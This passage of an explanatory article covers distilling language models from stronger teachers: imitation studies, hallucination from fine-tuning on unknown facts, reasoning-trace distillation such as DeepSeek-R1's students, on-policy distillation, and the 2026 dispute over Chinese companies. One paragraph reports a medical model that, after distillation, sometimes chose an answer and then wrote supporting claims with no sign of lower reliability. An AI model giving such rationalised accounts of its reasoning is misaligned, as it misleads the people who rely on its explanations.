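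Other results suggest that the claim is too strong for skills. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* gives evidence that style and format stop improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separates shallow changes in how a model words its output from deeper ones. The shallow changes were enough to make a model safe and polite, which fits the Berkeley results on toxicity. But the model still did worse than the fully trained one on maths problems and a test of truthfulness, so full training had changed more than wording.

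*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) offers perhaps the best way to reconcile these findings. It considers how much extra information a model needs to perform well. Pretraining already put strong performance within reach, but later training greatly reduced the information needed to achieve it and raised the best maths score of one small model, SmolLM3, from 58.4 to 82.8 percent. "Bringing out what the model already knows" can therefore include large gains in measured ability. Gudibande and colleagues showed that their broad data did not produce such gains.

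### Does imitation teach a model to guess?

The researchers also warned that training a student model on facts it lacks may teach it to make things up. If so, developers might do better not to imitate stronger models at all.

The idea came from earlier writers. Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, explained how it could happen. Suppose a teacher's answer $x$ depends on a fact $h$ that the teacher knows and the student doesn't. A student that copies the teacher as well as it can will produce answers with probability

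$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

where $P(h)$ is the student's own estimate of how likely each version of the fact is. Sampling from this is the same as picking a version at random and then writing as if it were certain. For example, if the student gives Vienna a 40 percent chance of being someone's birthplace, it will name Vienna 40 percent of the time and other cities the rest of the time, always in the teacher's confident tone. It will rarely admit to not knowing, because the teacher had no reason to. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar point in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he listed a model's failure to express its uncertainty as one of two main types of hallucination.

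Gekhman, Yona and colleagues ran the first careful test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked Google's PaLM 2-S a large set of factual questions, repeating each one many times with different examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

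The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, but they did a lot of harm after 50 passes, when the model had memorised everything. Between those two points, the accuracy of a model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5 to 25.8 percent overall, and from 95.6 to 55.8 percent on questions that the original model had reliably answered. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented the decline, although the model then answered fewer than 60 percent of the questions.

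This supports the warning, but it probably doesn't explain why the Berkeley group's own models did worse on Natural Questions. The group made a single pass over its training data, and Gekhman and colleagues found that the harm came late in training.

It is also unclear whether guessing is the cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer models and found that accuracy fell by about 15 points on facts the models had known. They then taught a model facts about invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes. With a million invented places, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the codes lowered it by at most 4. A learned habit of guessing should have done equal damage in both cases, so new facts seem to disturb the model's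 memory of similar old ones.

Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. By the end, its accuracy on facts it had known was 7.4 points below its peak, but only 2.6 points below where it started. The loss of accuracy was much smaller with this real instruction data than in the laboratory version.

Their experiment counts errors only on facts the model used to know, whereas Gao's argument is about what a model does when it never knew the answer. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that argument in *Stick to What You Know*. They split the answers in a human-written instruction dataset into single claims and questioned the base model to find out which ones it knew. They then trained three versions of the model, varying only the share of knowledge-dependent claims that the base model already knew, and asked each version for biographies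 of 500 people.

| Known claims in training | Refusals, out of 500 | Claims supported by evidence, in the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

Although all three versions were trained on the same number of refusals, training on claims outside the model's existing knowledge made it far more likely to write a biography even when it lacked the facts, much as Gao predicted. The cautious model, however, produced fewer correct claims in total than the one trained on an even mixture. The two explanations are compatible, and the evidence suggests that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts both disrupts a model's existing knowledge and makes it less likely to refuse when it lacks an answer.

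### Other explanations for the results

The comparison of base models mixes size with other differences. The smallest model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the other two were LLaMA models from 2023 with newer training data and methods. Only the step from 7B to 13B changes size within one family. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged that they used size as a stand-in for quality. Their results suggest that a better base model makes a better imitation model, but don't show how much of the improvement is due to size. Their claim about where effort has the most leverage also depends on costs, which they didn't compare. They got their conversations free, while pretraining a model is expensive.

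The Natural Questions scores may also partly reflect the format of the answers. The benchmark requires an exact match, and the group's targeted data had answers only a few words long. In Meta's report on LLaMA's successor, *Llama 2* (2023), the original LLaMA-7B scores 16.8 on Natural Questions with no examples in the prompt and 22.0 with five. The Berkeley group's 7B model gained about the same amount from targeted imitation, going from 17 to 22. Five examples can't have taught LLaMA thousands of new facts, so much of the imitation model's progress may have been learning to answer briefly.

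The same problem could explain some of the losses, because a model trained on chat may give the right answer in a full sentence and get no credit for it. The group's prompt asked for one or two words, but they suspected that conversational training conflicted with the benchmarks. A fall from 17 to 10 therefore doesn't show that the model forgot 7 percent of the answers.

The flat results on other benchmarks may also depend on the details of training, since Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained the same base model on ShareGPT conversations and improved its scores on MMLU and grade-school maths.

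Gudibande and colleagues listed three weaknesses in their study. ChatGPT's training data might have contained some of the test questions, which would make the gap between it and the imitation models look larger than it was. They tried only supervised fine-tuning, but a developer could also have the teacher give feedback on the student's answers, for example by ranking them for reinforcement learning. They also used simple methods to collect data, while a developer could choose the queries from which the student would learn most.

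The group softened their conclusion between versions. In 2023 they called imitation "a false promise" and wrote that closing the gap with proprietary models would, using current methods, take an "unwieldy" amount of data or a better base model. In 2024 they described imitation as useful for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic output, though it still fell short in many ways. The later wording fits their data better, particularly the results on summarisation.

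### What imitation is good for

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" recommended imitation to developers who already have a strong base model and want to avoid paying people to write training examples. It also described imitation as practical for copying a single skill. It predicted that an imitation model would inherit its teacher's biases and mistakes, and that the teacher's ability would roughly limit its own.

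"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" also draws a commercial lesson similar to Yudkowsky's. A company that pretrains a much better base model than its rivals can keep its lead, while one that adds secret fine-tuning data to a freely available base model is easier to copy.

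## Does the critique still hold when models copy reasoning?

The critique still holds for factual knowledge, but much less for mathematics and programming. Since early 2025, developers have trained student models on their teachers' reasoning traces (the steps a model writes before its final answer) as well as on the answers, and have started from much stronger base models than LLaMA. Some of these students come close to their teachers at competition mathematics, but most answer factual questions no better than before this training, and often worse.

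### What a trace adds to an answer

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a question asking how far a man drives in nine years if he covers 37,000 miles every four months. Training on the answer alone makes 999,000 more probable after that question, but the student model could achieve this by memorising the number. A reasoning trace breaks the problem into steps: a year has three four-month periods, three times 37,000 is 111,000, and nine times that is 999,000. Each step is easy given the ones before it, and similar steps recur in other problems.

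With a question $x$, a trace $z$ and an answer $a$, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(z \mid x) - \log p_\theta(a \mid x, z)$$

Without the trace, the loss is only $-\log p_\theta(a \mid x)$. The student has to do the whole calculation before writing the first token of the answer. With the trace, it can write down intermediate results and use them. This fits the large gain in grade-school maths that LLaMA-13B got from human-written worked reasoning in 2023.

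Student models seem to learn mainly the procedure in a reasoning trace rather than its facts. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a small model attempt 3,000 maths problems 16 times each. They trained some students on the 22,222 attempts with correct final answers and others on the 25,778 with wrong ones. The students trained on wrong attempts reached 97.7 percent of the accuracy of those trained on correct attempts on maths benchmarks. They also improved on the problems whose wrong solutions they had trained on. One student gained 21.5 points on those problems, compared with 23.3 for its counterpart trained on correct solutions.

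A student model that had memorised the content would have repeated the wrong answers. But an attempt can end in a wrong answer even if most of its steps are sound, so the experiment doesn't show that training on nonsense would work equally well.

### The students of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1 and six smaller models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company made the smaller ones by fine-tuning open Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 samples generated with R1. DeepSeek used only supervised fine-tuning for them, as the Stanford group had for Alpaca.

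DeepSeek also took the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model and trained it by reinforcement learning instead, where the model attempts problems and training reinforces its successful attempts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AIME (a US high-school mathematics competition), MATH-500 (competition problems of varying difficulty), GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

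| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, trained on R1's output | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's output | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

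Training by imitation beat more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on every test, by 25.6 points on AIME. DeepSeek added that going beyond existing models may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, since imitation requires a teacher model that already exists. The smallest student model beat GPT-4o at mathematics but trailed it by 16 points in both science and programming.

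In *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model scored 26.7 on AIME, 84.0 on MATH-500 and 49.0 on GPQA. If those scores stand in for the 32B student's starting point, training on R1's output closed 86 percent of the student's gap with its teacher on AIME, 77 percent on MATH-500 and 58 percent on GPQA. In the Berkeley study, broad imitation closed none of the gap on the maths and coding benchmarks.

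These results loosely fit the exception that Gudibande and colleagues made for well-covered tasks and strong base models. One dataset improved performance in mathematics, science and programming together, which is much broader than a single task. It was also probably much larger than any dataset the Berkeley group tried. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on one set of competition questions. If the 800,000 samples averaged only a quarter of that length, they would total about 1.8 billion tokens, twelve times the largest Berkeley dataset.

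*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests whether training gave DeepSeek's 7B student new abilities or brought out ones it already had. It compares the student with its base model when both get many attempts at each problem. If training had only made existing solutions more likely, the base model should have caught up as the number of attempts grew. It stayed well behind, and the paper concludes that the student had learned new reasoning patterns from R1. However, the student's attempts were probably much longer, so it also had more computation per attempt.

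### From 1,000 examples to 1.2 million

Muennighoff and colleagues showed how little data can be enough. They chose 1,000 varied, hard questions from a pool of about 59,000, dropping nearly all that either of two Qwen models could already solve. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote the reasoning traces, and an automated grader judged only 53.6 percent of the solutions correct. Fine-tuning the instruction-tuned 32B Qwen model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

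The student's AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent, or from eight to fifteen of the 30 problems. Its teacher scored 60.0 percent. The student solved two more problems when the researchers blocked its attempts to end its reasoning and added the word "Wait". Choosing the examples carefully seems to have mattered, since training on 1,000 random ones gave only 36.7 percent. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3 percent, one problem more than the selected 1,000.

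Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model learned to reason during pretraining and that their examples activated this ability. Gudibande and colleagues had made the same assumption about fine-tuning. If the assumption is right, s1 supports Gudibande and colleagues' account of how fine-tuning works, but it also shows that a strong base model can have much unused ability.

Other evidence suggests that more data still helps. For *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset, most of them with a 7B Qwen student. Scores rose as they increased the data from 316 to 31,600 examples. They then built a set of 1.2 million examples, with 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. The student trained on it averaged 55.3 across twelve benchmarks, compared with 24.0 for what appears to be the same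 model before training. On AIME 2025, which they had kept out of their experiments, the score rose from 8.0 to 53.3.

This is hard to reconcile with the flat curves in the Berkeley study. It need not conflict with s1, whose student was more than four times as large and whose main test had only 30 problems. The gain also did not extend to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many academic subjects, where the trained model scored 10.2 and the apparently untrained one 12.7.

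One of the paper's headline comparisons, a 20.5-point lead over DeepSeek's 7B student on GPQA, depends on which score is used for that student. Guha and colleagues measured it at 33.2, but DeepSeek had reported 49.1, which would reduce the lead to 4.6 points.

### Factual knowledge

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested four of DeepSeek's student models on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the much harder SimpleQA. The table shows the results beside the AIME scores that DeepSeek reported.

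| Model | AIME 2024 | SimpleQA, before and after training | TriviaQA, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 28.5 | 79.0 |

The Qwen 32B student came within about seven points of R1 on AIME but answered only about a quarter as many SimpleQA questions correctly. Each of the four students averaged lower on the two factual tests than its base model. The Berkeley group found a similar result with Natural Questions in 2023.

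Part of the drop may come from the test itself. Yao and colleagues put three worked examples in every prompt, and DeepSeek warns that such examples consistently make R1 perform worse. R1's students may share that weakness. But a fairer prompt would have to raise the smaller students' scores a lot to bring them near R1's.

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compares a medical model before and after training on a teacher model's reasoning traces. After training, its final answers were more accurate, but the individual claims in its reasoning were less accurate. The model sometimes settled on an answer and then wrote claims to support it. It used cautious wording about as often as before, so a reader would have had no warning that its reasoning was less reliable.

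### How large is the gain in "The Distillation Game"?

Allouah and colleagues tested imitation of proprietary models directly by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on outputs from three commercial models. Companies that sell reasoning models often hide the full reasoning trace and show a summary, so the Llama model learned from summaries. The researchers then tested it on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

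| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The gain on GSM8K looks enormous partly because the starting score is suspiciously low. The untuned model got about ten answers right out of 1,319, whereas plain LLaMA-13B had scored 14.5 percent in the 2023 tests. The untuned model probably often failed to give an answer the scoring program could recognise.

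Training on questions and answers should have fixed that problem, and it added less than three points. However, it also trained the student to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. A fairer baseline would be the untuned model with a few worked examples in its prompt to show it how to write out its steps and present a final answer. Without that comparison, there is no way to tell how much of the 50-point gain came from clearer answers, from a habit of writing out steps, or from better steps.

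On MATH, answers alone account for between 67 and 92 percent of the total gain. Traces added only 0.8 to 5.1 points more.

The choice of teacher made surprisingly little difference. When Allouah and colleagues used full traces from DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, the same Llama model reached about 57 percent on GSM8K and 15 percent on MATH. The three commercial models were therefore no better overall as teachers than an open 7B model, although their summaries may have left out useful detail. The Llama model's capacity seems to have been the main limit, as Gudibande and colleagues would have predicted.

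The main subject of "The Distillation Game" is whether a provider can prevent such copying. Allouah and colleagues model it as a contest in which the provider alters its outputs to make them less useful for training, and the student gives more weight to the most useful ones. Their own defence picks each token from a blend of the teacher's probabilities and those of a small stand-in for the student:

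$$p(y) \propto p_{\text{teacher}}(y)^{1-\gamma}\, p_{\text{stand-in}}(y)^{\gamma}$$

A larger $\gamma$ protects more but makes the teacher less accurate. At one setting, the defence cut the student's GSM8K score from 57 to 39 percent when the student treated all examples equally, but only to 49 percent when it treated them unequally. The teacher's own score fell from 87 to 82 percent. An earlier, slower defence initially cut the student's score to 34 percent, but the score rose to 52 percent once the student adapted.

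### Limits, and on-policy distillation

Small student models often learn poorly from very strong teachers. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that models with up to three billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long reasoning traces or larger teachers. Mixing long traces with short ones worked better. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites evidence that even a small amount of long-trace data can make a small student much worse.

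The strongest model is not always the best teacher. Guha and colleagues found that students trained on QwQ-32B's outputs outscored those trained on R1's, by 1.9 points with programming data and 2.6 with mathematics data, although R1 itself does better than QwQ-32B on most of the tests.

The Berkeley complaint about style also applies to some student models that copy only the appearance of reasoning. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes models that repeat themselves or keep reconsidering without ever giving an answer.

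A further difficulty is that the student trains on the teacher's text but later has to continue its own. If it had a 0.1 percent chance at each token of writing something the teacher never would, it would complete a 65-token Alpaca answer without such an error 94 percent of the time, but an 8,793-token trace only about once in 6,600 attempts. After the first error, the student has to continue from text that its training examples may not cover.

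On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the responses and the teacher score them. The teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each token, and training reduces

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S}\left[\log \frac{p_S(y \mid x)}{p_T(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $p_S$ is the student's distribution over responses and $p_T$ the teacher's. The loss is high when the student often writes things that the teacher would rarely write. The student gets corrections on its own mistakes, and it can concentrate on the part of the teacher's behaviour that it is able to reproduce. The method dates from before 2026, but AI companies now use it at industrial scale, according to Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*

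Zhang and colleagues doubt that accumulating errors are the main reason on-policy distillation helps. They made a teacher by applying reinforcement learning to a small model, then trained the original model to imitate it. The student matched the teacher after ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text, and on-policy distillation was neither better nor faster. But when they used ordinary fine-tuning to train a 3B Llama model to imitate the far stronger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the student fell well short of the teacher. On this evidence, the larger problem is that a student may be unable to represent what its teacher does.

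Mistakes by the teacher may be another reason to prefer the on-policy method. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a teacher makes random errors, the number of examples needed to learn from its text can grow exponentially with the length of the response. With feedback on the student's own text, the number grows at most with the square of the length. In the paper's GSM8K experiment, on-policy training did much better than training on the teacher's text when the teacher was error-prone, and about equally well when it was reliable.

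Theoretical results are mixed. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) proved in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* that a suitable algorithm can learn from teacher-written text with an equally good guarantee, and that common on-policy objectives can fail.

Access is a more immediate obstacle for anyone copying a proprietary model. Standard on-policy distillation requires the probabilities the teacher assigns to the student's text, which the Stanford group did not have. Zhang and colleagues mention a newer variant that does not need them.

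### The dispute over Chinese companies

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models, much as OpenAI's terms did when the Stanford group made Alpaca.

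Accounts differ on how much the practice has helped. In November 2026, Reuters cited an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

The experiments make a substantial effect plausible. Training on reasoning traces improved a 32B model much more than reinforcement learning did, and even summaries from commercial models helped a small student model. But reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher's traces, raised DeepSeek's R1-Zero, built on the V3 base model, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME 2024.

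DeepSeek says that it pretrained V3 only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add model-written text. It acknowledges that some pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly. To rule out earlier exposure to reasoning traces, it also applied reinforcement learning to a 7B Qwen model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. That model scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This is the company's own account and covers only its early models, so it doesn't cover the accusations made in 2026.

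The models distilled from R1 mostly support the Berkeley prediction that a better base model protects a company's lead more than secret fine-tuning data does. Fine-tuning alone gave open base models most of R1's mathematical skill, but the distilled models still lacked most of the knowledge that R1 had and their base models didn't.

The prediction is less reassuring for American companies when a rival also has a strong base model. DeepSeek pretrained V3, with 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gave it a far stronger base than the Stanford group had in LLaMA-7B. Copied traces could save such a company much of the cost of developing reasoning. When pretraining data already contains a competitor's answers, it is also harder to distinguish building a base model from imitating one. Measuring the effect would require training the same large model with and without the American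 outputs. The estimates Reuters reported come from unnamed people, not from such a comparison.
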